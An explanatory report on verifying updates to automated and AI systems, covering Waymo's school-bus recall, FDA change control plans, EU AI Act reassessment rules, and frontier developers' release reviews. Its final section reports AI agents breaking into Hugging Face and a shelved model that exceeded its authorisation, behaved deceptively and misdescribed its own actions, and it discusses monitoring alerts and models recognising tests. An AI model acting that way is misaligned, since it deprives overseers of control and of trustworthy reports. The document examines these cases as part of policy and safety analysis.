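Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting at a bus with flashing lights as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. Like the compiler bug in Anthropic's serving code, the weakness had existed for some time before a change elsewhere exposed it.

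Waymo admits all of this in a legal filing, so it seems safe to accept that the August release introduced this fault. But the cars may sometimes have failed to stop for school buses before then. Waymo found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of such events, which suggests that some had already happened. When NHTSA opened *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it considered earlier incidents likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations between May 2025 and late January, but without a date for each one, nobody can tell whether any came before the August release.

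The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes an Austin school district spokesman as saying that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. Waymo's filing attributed only 12 citations to the fault, which leaves out at least eight of Austin's.

Waymo has not explained why its checks missed the problem. Its criteria cover traffic rules, but perhaps nobody expected a change in how the software predicts other people's movements to affect how the cars behave around school buses. OpenAI's engineers similarly had no obvious reason to test a memory feature for flattery. Two of Waymo's criteria also conflict at a school bus, because the law requires the car to wait, but waiting counts against it under the targets for delays.

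The gradual rollout could easily have missed the fault too. Waymo received 12 citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, while its fleet drove roughly 14 million miles. That is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had the new version, those cars would drive about 100,000 miles a week, and Waymo would expect a citation only every 12 weeks. Some failures led to no citation, so close monitoring could have found the fault sooner. Waymo says it found the first known case through monitoring rather than a complaint.

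### Whether the fix worked

On 24 November an NHTSA official, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo about 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. In one, according to the district, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district complained that five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo had reassured it about software updates in a letter of 5 November, as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars did not receive the fix until 17 November, so those five incidents do not prove that it failed.

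Later incidents are harder to attribute to old software. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another violation on 1 December, when every affected car had the new software. By 23 January the district had counted 23 violations.

The best-documented later case had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the 12 January incident. The Waymo car stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did. It then sent a message to a remote worker in Michigan asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hit, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

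A simulation of the driving software alone might have counted this as a success up to the point where the car requested help. The test would also have to include the remote worker to catch the failure, just as a test of OpenAI's monitors needs to include the staff who receive the alerts.

Austin's figures suggest that violations became less frequent, but they do not establish it. If the city's schools were open for about 14 weeks before 24 November and six weeks between then and 23 January, the rate fell from about 1.4 violations a week to 0.7. If the underlying rate had not changed, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The comparison also does not account for any change in how much Waymo drove in Austin.

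In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether Waymo's school-bus recall remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the fix. NHTSA has not yet found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is not public, and that without it a majority reveals little about the incident rate.

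If NHTSA counted 50 incidents, 20 in the nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix and 30 in the roughly 34 school weeks since, the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.9. If the split were 5 and 45, the rate would have risen from 0.6 to 1.3. In both cases, most of the incidents came after the fix, and the cars were still breaking the law.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for part of that time and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

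### When a fix counts as verified

Waymo had to verify that it had removed the fault and that its cars now stopped for school buses. Its recall filing mentions "successful validation" of the fix but does not describe the tests. Waymo's full set of collision-avoidance tests took several weeks in 2022, but it began installing this fix six days after the committee's decision, so it probably relied on a shorter check.

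A team can check that the fault is gone by replaying the recorded failures on the old and new software and then trying variants of them, as with the Slack incident at OpenAI. The set below is illustrative.

| Situation | What the car should do | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded failure | Stay stopped | The original fault |
| The same, with a city bus waiting behind | Stay stopped | The car still puts clearing the way first |
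| Approach from a side street or the opposite direction | Stop and wait | A fix that depends on the road layout |
| Unusual lights, rain or darkness | Stop and wait | The car does not recognise the signals |
| Other drivers pass the bus | Stay stopped | The car follows the traffic |
| A remote worker wrongly says the signals are off | Stay stopped and ask again | One human error is enough to cause a violation |
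| Lights off and stop arm folded | Drive on | The car never passes a parked bus |

Waymo seems to have recognised that it needed more varied data. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo met with the Austin school district in December, after installing the fix, to discuss collecting data on different light patterns and conditions.

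Even a good set of test variants contains only situations that somebody thought of, and a wrong answer from a remote worker may not have been among them. The strongest evidence that the fix worked is therefore a lower rate of violations on the road. Waymo says that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 5,000 a week and had failed at one in 2,000 before the fix, 6,000 encounters without a failure, or just over a week of driving, would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. Showing with 95% confidence that it had fallen by at least 90% would take 60,000 encounters without a failure, or 12 weeks. If there were one failure in that time, it would take about 95,000 encounters, or 19 weeks.

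Waymo couldn't reasonably have withheld the fix for 12 weeks while cars running the old software kept passing buses. It could have released the fix after the replays and variants, told the district and the regulator that the evidence was provisional, and published the number of encounters and violations each month. The recall filing instead describes the remedy as complete. Waymo's logs alone are not enough for a reliable count, because a car that fails to recognise a bus's signals may also fail to record the violation. The cameras on Austin's buses, which film passing vehicles, provide an independent check.

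Because the November release also contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, a lower rate would not show which change had produced it. Identifying the change matters to engineers who want to learn from the fix, but it matters much less for the safety of children getting off the bus.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo defends its cars as much safer than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the company's figures of 80% fewer injury crashes, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo also says that none of the school-bus incidents involved a collision, and it is confident that its cars do better around school buses than people do. That claim is more plausible because five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, but Waymo has not published the comparison.

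These crash figures should carry significant weight in deciding whether Waymo should operate at all, but they are much less useful for judging the August release. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone is not counted as a crash, so the crash record could keep improving while violations increased. A fault in shared software also affects thousands of cars at once, rather than the single car a careless person drives, but shared software allowed Waymo to update the whole fleet in 12 days.

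Waymo could also have reduced the risk without a working fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when students were arriving and leaving. The company refused, according to the district's statement in CBT News. It later accepted restrictions for other faults. *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Waymo tightened their weather limits and changed their maps while it worked on a software remedy. It also restricted freeway driving when its cars had trouble with construction zones, according to NHTSA.

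Restricting service near schools would have led some passengers to travel with human drivers, who crash more often according to Waymo's figures and also pass stopped school buses. This is a good reason not to suspend the service for a year, but a weak reason not to suspend it near schools for a few hours on school days until the fix was ready. Waymo could have used its trip records to check the same day that the restriction was working.

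## Rules on changing an AI system in the United States and Europe

Waymo needed no federal approval before it deployed its August 2025 release on public roads. The maker of an AI medical device in the United States usually needs approval to start selling it and further approval for any later change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that expects to retrain its device could therefore need a new application for every improvement. To avoid this, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers apply once for a set of future changes, using a predetermined change control plan. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, and a voluntary code covers the most capable general-purpose models.

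### What FDA approves in advance

Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. A change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new submission, which is the application a manufacturer makes before selling a device. FDA's current guidance on what a plan should contain is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). FDA issued it on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025), and it keeps the three parts from the December 2024 edition.

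| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for a hospital alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer may make | Retraining on new patient records to reduce false alarms |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, with pass marks set in advance | A test on records from hospitals that supplied no training data |
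| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks | Fewer interruptions for nurses, but a risk of missing patients who are getting worse |

The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for updating devices. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and should represent the patients who will use the device. A plan can cover both automatic and manual updates.

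The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law. But once FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it, although it can decide not to make a planned change. Releasing a significant change that departs from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

### Three changes to a hospital alarm

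According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the August edition of the FDA's guidance includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The scenarios in the December 2024 edition cover six products, including patient monitoring software. The details below are illustrative.

Suppose hospital software tracks breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and alerts a nurse when a patient may be deteriorating. The version FDA reviewed detected 380 of 400 deteriorations in the test records (95%) and raised 10 false alarms per 100 patient-days. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms if the new version detects at least 372 of the 400 (93%) and raises no more false alarms than before.

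| Proposed change | Test result | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on records from new hospitals | 378 detected (94.5%), 7 false alarms | Release it under the plan |
| Retrain again, with a stronger penalty for false alarms | 366 detected (91.5%), 4 false alarms | Revise it, or apply to FDA |
| Predict deterioration six hours ahead | The protocol has no test for this | Apply to FDA |

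The first change is in the plan and passes the protocol, so the manufacturer records its analysis, updates the labelling as the plan specifies and releases the new version. The third change is outside the plan. Even if the predictions are accurate, a nurse would use a six-hour warning differently from an alarm about a patient who is already getting worse, and FDA has not reviewed any evidence about the use of the six-hour warning.

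The second change is on the list of permitted modifications but fails the test. It might still be good for patients, because nurses who hear 60% fewer false alarms may respond faster to the real ones, which could make up for 14 missed detections. The plan cannot settle this, since its pass marks are based on a judgement that FDA and the manufacturer made before seeing the result. In a new submission, the manufacturer could argue for a different balance between false alarms and missed detections.

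The bank in the earlier example also set its thresholds in advance, but it could have changed them on its own. OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but the alarm's manufacturer cannot set aside a failed detection test without going back to the regulator.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

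| Element of the plan | Share of the 43 plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How users will learn of changes | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. A manufacturer does not need a plan if it keeps its software fixed or makes only changes too minor to require a submission, so the 5.4% does not mean that the other manufacturers change their devices without control. FDA also authorised many of these devices before it issued the December 2024 guidance. A better measure of missed opportunities would be the number of submissions for changes that a plan could have covered.

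The study drew on FDA databases, so its disclosure figures probably reflect what the public can read about a plan rather than everything FDA reviewed. FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, test methods, performance requirements and how users will be informed. It does not list the impact assessment, and it lets manufacturers withhold trade secrets. A hospital may therefore know that retraining is allowed without knowing which risks the manufacturer considered.

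Among plans that explained how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on labelling or instructions for use, 33% on notices in the device's interface and 30% on direct correspondence. More than half used two or more methods. A changed manual is easy to miss, so an interface notice seems better for a nurse whose alarm has just become less sensitive.

FDA may extend its advice on change control plans beyond AI to medical devices in general. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a planned final guidance on the subject.

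### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and assessing whether someone should receive credit. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. This assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider does the assessment itself.

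A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) of the Act defines this as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Suppose an employer uses software that ranks job applicants. Retraining it could affect its accuracy or how it treats different groups, so unplanned retraining may well be a substantial modification. Using it to decide which staff to dismiss would change its purpose, even if the model stayed the same. Correcting a spelling mistake on the results page would not affect the software's accuracy, its treatment of different groups or its purpose.

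The EU AI Act's nearest equivalent to FDA's predetermined change control plan is Article 43(4), which covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

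EU law is less clear about systems that providers retrain by hand every few months. Its definition of a substantial modification excludes any change planned in the first assessment, but the explicit exemption in Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn. FDA's guidance covers both manual and automatic updates. A provider in Europe would be wise to document planned retraining as thoroughly as automatic learning.

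A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. That company may not have the training records or test results it would need to repeat the assessment.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's own list of high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In general, a system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Companies therefore do not have to reassess every old system at once, but they also have a reason not to redesign outdated ones.

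### When the Code of Practice requires a new assessment

A general-purpose model such as GPT-5 has no single purpose, so the Act treats the most capable of these models separately. Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

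The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties after an update. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides more in its chapter on safety and security. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary tool for meeting the Act's obligations. A provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties. Even for signatories, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

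The Code has two levels of reassessment. Throughout a model's life, a signatory runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. It can base these points on time, training compute, user access or the tools available to the model. If an incident or the test results give cause for concern, the signatory tests more widely.

In the full process, a signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The signatory completes the process before releasing a model and records the result in a Model Report for the European AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the later requirement as applying before a significant update.

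A signatory has to update the report and repeat the full process only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples.

| Ground for an update | Illustration |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider named in the report as voiding its justification has come about | The justification assumed that the model could not copy itself, and now it can |
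| The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources have changed materially | Further training, additional tools or more computing power per answer |
| Its use or integration into other systems has changed materially | Companies start using a chat model to run water treatment plants |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | Agents escape from a test environment, as at OpenAI in July 2026 |
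| The earlier tests now look invalid, or much better ones exist | Researchers find that the model recognised the tests and behaved differently |

The first ground is the reverse of the FDA's plan, in which a device manufacturer lists the changes it may make without another review. A model provider instead lists the conditions under which its existing review no longer holds. This list is easier to write for a model with thousands of uses, but it leaves the provider to judge every unlisted change.

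If a provider's deliberate change to a model causes the problem, the provider has to finish the assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available. If the cause is something else, such as an incident, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. It then has to give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. In some cases, a provider acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 business days longer. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release.

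Signatories also update the report at least every six months for models that are "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". They can skip this if the model has not changed in a relevant way since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

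The last exception lets a provider reuse evidence from one model for another. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must have completed the full process with acceptable risks, and the AI Office must have its report. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without going through the process. In either case, the provider must know the reference model in detail, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

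The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk.

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. On quick, relevant benchmarks, each of its scores is "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" that of the reference model. The provider can disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially raise the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference, in design, behaviour or safeguards for example, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

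Suppose the reference model solves 48% of a set of hacking tasks and 30% of a set of biology tasks, while a cheaper version solves 41% and 35%. The comparison applies to each risk separately, so the cheaper version can qualify for hacking. Despite its lower average, it fails the second condition for biological risk unless the provider can show that the five-point increase makes no material difference.

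A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for the risk in question. This exemption makes sense for a smaller copy of a well-tested model, but the benchmarks mainly measure what a model can do, and a less capable model may be more likely to ignore its instructions. The third condition is supposed to cover such changes in behaviour, but it refers to *known* differences, and a provider that runs only lightweight tests will know of fewer of them.

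If the reference model loses its status, for example because an incident reveals a risk that the tests missed, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the missing parts of the assessment. The model that relied on the reference can stay on sale during that time, which is long given that the evidence supporting it has failed.

### A retrained model, a new prompt and a new tool

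The three sets of rules treat the same kinds of update differently.

| Change | FDA-regulated device | High-risk system under the AI Act | General-purpose model under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | No submission if it follows the plan; otherwise probably one if the change is significant | No new assessment if planned and documented; otherwise one if it affects compliance or purpose | Full assessment first if it materially undermines the safety justification |
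| New system prompt | A submission only if the effect is significant and outside the plan | A new assessment only if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | The same test; the report also includes the prompt |
| New tool | Probably a submission if it changes what the device is for and the plan does not cover it | Substantial if it changes the purpose | The same test; the Code names additional tools as an example |

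Retraining is the easiest case because the rules were written with it in mind. The Code lists "further post-training" as a possible reason for a new assessment, but the change has to be material. Retraining a model to find software vulnerabilities would probably be material, though retraining it to write better poetry probably wouldn't.

A new system prompt is harder to classify because its length is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic's one-line instruction to keep answers short lowered Claude's score on one evaluation by 3%. If the same line were added to software that ranks job applicants and made it less accurate, it could be a substantial modification. A small loss of coding ability has little to do with systemic risk, so the Code would almost certainly not require a full assessment of Anthropic's change and would have given its customers no added protection.

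It is less clear whether the Code would cover a change like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. That update came out about three months before the Code, but a similar one today could fall under it, because the Code includes public mental health among the areas that providers draw on when they list possible risks. The provider would also have to conclude that flattery posed a systemic risk and that the update had made that risk materially worse. Because the rule depends on the provider recognising a change as important, it works poorly when the provider has not measured the change. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it would have had little evidence for either conclusion.

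A new tool can increase a model's possible effects without changing its weights or its answers to old test questions. Letting a hospital alarm order medicine would probably count as a change of purpose under both FDA rules and the AI Act. Giving a general-purpose model web access does not change a stated purpose, but it could let the model send stolen data or attack other computers. The Code requires evaluators to test a model with the tools it is expected to have in use, so results from a model without web access would be poor evidence about one that has it.

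### Faster corrections and accumulated changes

The best argument for advance approval is that delaying an update can also harm people. Suppose a retrained hospital alarm would catch one deterioration a day that the current version misses. If testing under an authorised plan takes three weeks and a new submission adds three months, hospitals will miss about 90 more deteriorations while they wait. A manufacturer that faces such delays may also save up its improvements for one large release, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a fault.

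The Code does not require providers to wait for approval, but a full assessment is slow. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. An emergency rollback should not be delayed if the earlier version's assessment still holds, because restoring that version does not weaken the case for accepting its risks. A new fix that changes the model in unfamiliar ways might need a full assessment, and the provider could restrict the product in the meantime.

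The objection to advance approval is that small permitted changes can add up to a system that nobody has properly tested. Suppose the alarm's plan had allowed each version to detect up to four fewer deteriorations than the one before. Five updates could then reduce its detections from 380 out of 400 to 360, doubling the number it misses from 20 to 40, even though each update passed. Statisticians call a similar problem in drug trials "biocreep".

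A fixed floor prevents this decline, because the third update would fail the original requirement of 372 detections. US law applies the same principle when a manufacturer seeks FDA clearance for a device by comparing it with one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the comparison must use the version that FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become the new standard only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This rule stops one product's drift from becoming the starting point for the next, but does not limit how far the first product can drift under its own plan.

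Even with a fixed floor, a bad version can pass if the manufacturer makes enough attempts. A version with a true detection rate of only 91% would still have about a 9% chance of detecting 372 or more deteriorations in a sample of 400. If the manufacturer tested ten such versions with independent results, at least one would pass about 60% of the time. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require any version that passes to pass again on new records.

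A floor also protects only what is measured. If the protocol covers the number of detections but not their timing, five updates that each delay the alarm by two minutes will leave nurses with ten minutes less to act. As with the GPT-4o update, testing each change for its intended effect would not reveal the delay.

The European rules only partly address the accumulation of small changes. The definition of a substantial modification refers to "a change", so it is unclear whether a provider should count twenty small changes together. The Code's six-month update is more useful because it requires a provider to consider everything that has changed since its last report, which would cover 26 new versions if the provider released one every week. But the rule covers only a provider's most capable models, and a cheaper model with far more users may fall outside it. The Code also does not clearly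 prevent a provider from approving model B by comparison with A, and later C by comparison with B, even though C might not have passed a comparison with A.

Little research shows how well such controls work over many updates. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of methods for monitoring and controlling machine learning in use, and found that few had evaluated the methods in realistic settings or over long periods.

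Advance approval seems right for narrow changes with a measurable effect, such as retraining an alarm to reduce false positives. The case is weaker for changes to a chatbot's general behaviour, because nobody can list the possible effects beforehand. In both cases the provider should keep the last fully assessed version and, at set intervals, compare the current version with it on the complete test suite, including tests that no recent update was expected to affect. For the hospital alarm, that might mean one extra round of testing after every fifth update, which is little work compared with a new submission for each update.

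## Release decisions and safety cases at frontier developers

The EU's Code of Practice leaves the developer to judge whether an update has undermined its reasons for thinking a model safe. The quality of that judgement depends on what the developer tests, who reads the results and whether any of those people can stop a release. OpenAI has revised much of its procedure since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September 2026, it cancelled a release planned for October.

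### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, OpenAI makes it available to customers. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

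The reviews need different evidence. During training, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model's alignment, its tendency to act as its developers intend, so the main question is whether the sandbox would contain it. Employees can give a model access to Slack, code, internal systems and more of the internet, and a model that was safe in a sandbox may have been safe only because it could not reach anything. Once a model has this wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site.

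The review before internal use fills an important gap. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before, rather than after, broad use inside the company. OpenAI's long-horizon model, the one that posted its contest result on GitHub, had shown the need for this because staff were already using it when its failures came to light.

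OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff should respond when monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In June, on-call staff reviewed an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face and let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, uncertainty about the alert would have been enough reason to stop it. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

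In the same August post, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. No revision seems to have appeared by the start of December, so the April 2025 version is still the latest. OpenAI has announced its newer requirements in separate posts, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which are fixed rules and which are current practice.

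### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the decision among three bodies.

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders from several teams | Reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards |
| OpenAI leadership | Executives | Approves or rejects the recommendation |
| Safety and Security Committee | Members of the board | Oversees these decisions |

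OpenAI's advisory group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, but that leadership makes the final decision. The November 2026 post says only that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so some models may move from one stage to the next without the group seeing the evidence.

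Accounts of the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee differ. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reported in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* goes further, describing a committee that approves or rejects new systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt releases. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, describes its job more modestly as overseeing risk management.

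Whether a committee must approve a release or can only intervene matters most when the committee does nothing. A release that needs approval waits until the committee acts, while one that doesn't goes ahead unless somebody brings the committee a problem in time. The power to intervene is much weaker, because the executives who want to release a model may also control what the committee hears about it.

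The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the advisory group. The present rule has some merit, since executives answer for the whole company and an advisory group with a veto might become too cautious. But the group advises on the harms covered by the framework, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For harms that severe, it seems reasonable to make an override at least as difficult as a release, for example by requiring the board committee to agree and record why.

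OpenAI can also relax the requirements themselves if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, find that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI would make these judgments while under competitive pressure from that rival.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October for use in ChatGPT and Codex, because the model had not met its standards. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it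 described its own actions inaccurately.

The update did make the model less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But the new model also tried to use external tools when this could create safety risks. These results may be connected, because a model that learns to persist at difficult tasks may also persist when the obstacle is a restriction, as the long-horizon model did.

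Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 can be finished only by exceeding the model's permissions. The old model gives up on 200 of the 900 legitimate tasks and exceeds its permissions on 2 of the other 100. The new model gives up on 90 of the legitimate tasks and exceeds its permissions on 8 of the others.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks finished | 700 | 810 |
| Tasks finished by breaking the rules | 2 | 8 |
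| All tasks finished | 702 | 818 |

The completion rate rises from 70.2% to 81.8%, and the six additional violations count towards that increase. A developer has to score persistence and restraint separately to notice that persistence has improved at the expense of restraint.

OpenAI seems to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over failures in its behaviour, despite a gain that users would have liked. This is the clearest sign that OpenAI's process has changed since April 2025, when it released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6.

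OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but the reports do not specify whether the advisory group recommended it, leadership had wanted to go ahead, or the board committee was involved. The framework does not show who decided either. Its capability thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, not honesty or respect for instructions. It does require safeguards against a misaligned model in some circumstances.

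The scores and pass marks are also missing, so readers can't tell whether the model failed a fixed limit, for example by breaking its restrictions in 3% of tests when the limit was 2%, or whether senior staff disliked the results. If there was no limit, the next decision could go the other way on the same evidence. Circumstances may also have contributed to the decision to stop the release. OpenAI was already dealing with a pause in training, a Senate hearing and a request for an injunction in Florida, so releasing a less honest model that week would have been unusually damaging to the company. The stopped release is encouraging, but it does not show whether OpenAI would make the same decision under less pressure.

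### What triggers a new evaluation

The first frontier safety policies set numerical thresholds for retesting models. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as additional computing power. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning.

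A fixed threshold is easy to audit but can miss important changes. Under a fourfold trigger, six updates that each add 25% multiply effective compute by only 3.8, so the seventh is the first to require a full assessment. A new prompt or tool adds no training compute, so it would never trigger one. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run.

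OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, relies more on judgement. It says that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed, which does not commit the company to testing every update. As under the Code of Practice, OpenAI carries out a full assessment if its reasons for accepting the risks are materially undermined, and it lists in advance the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate those reasons. This list is probably the most useful part of the document, because staff will find it harder to explain away a condition they wrote down before the update.

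Developers also differ on who approves a model and what they do when the evidence is incomplete. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a danger threshold, it had to assume the model had crossed it. At Google DeepMind, a model that had reached a critical capability level could be generally released only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. DeepMind allowed for uncertainty by designing its tests to give a warning before a model reached that level. This margin works only if the model's abilities do not improve more than expected between rounds of tests.

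Both companies have since revised these policies. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation and misalignment to its framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of the three developers, found that all of them set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were inadequate, and that they typically planned tests during training and before and after deployment. Similar policies can still differ greatly in practice, since a promise to halt depends on who decides that a safeguard is inadequate.

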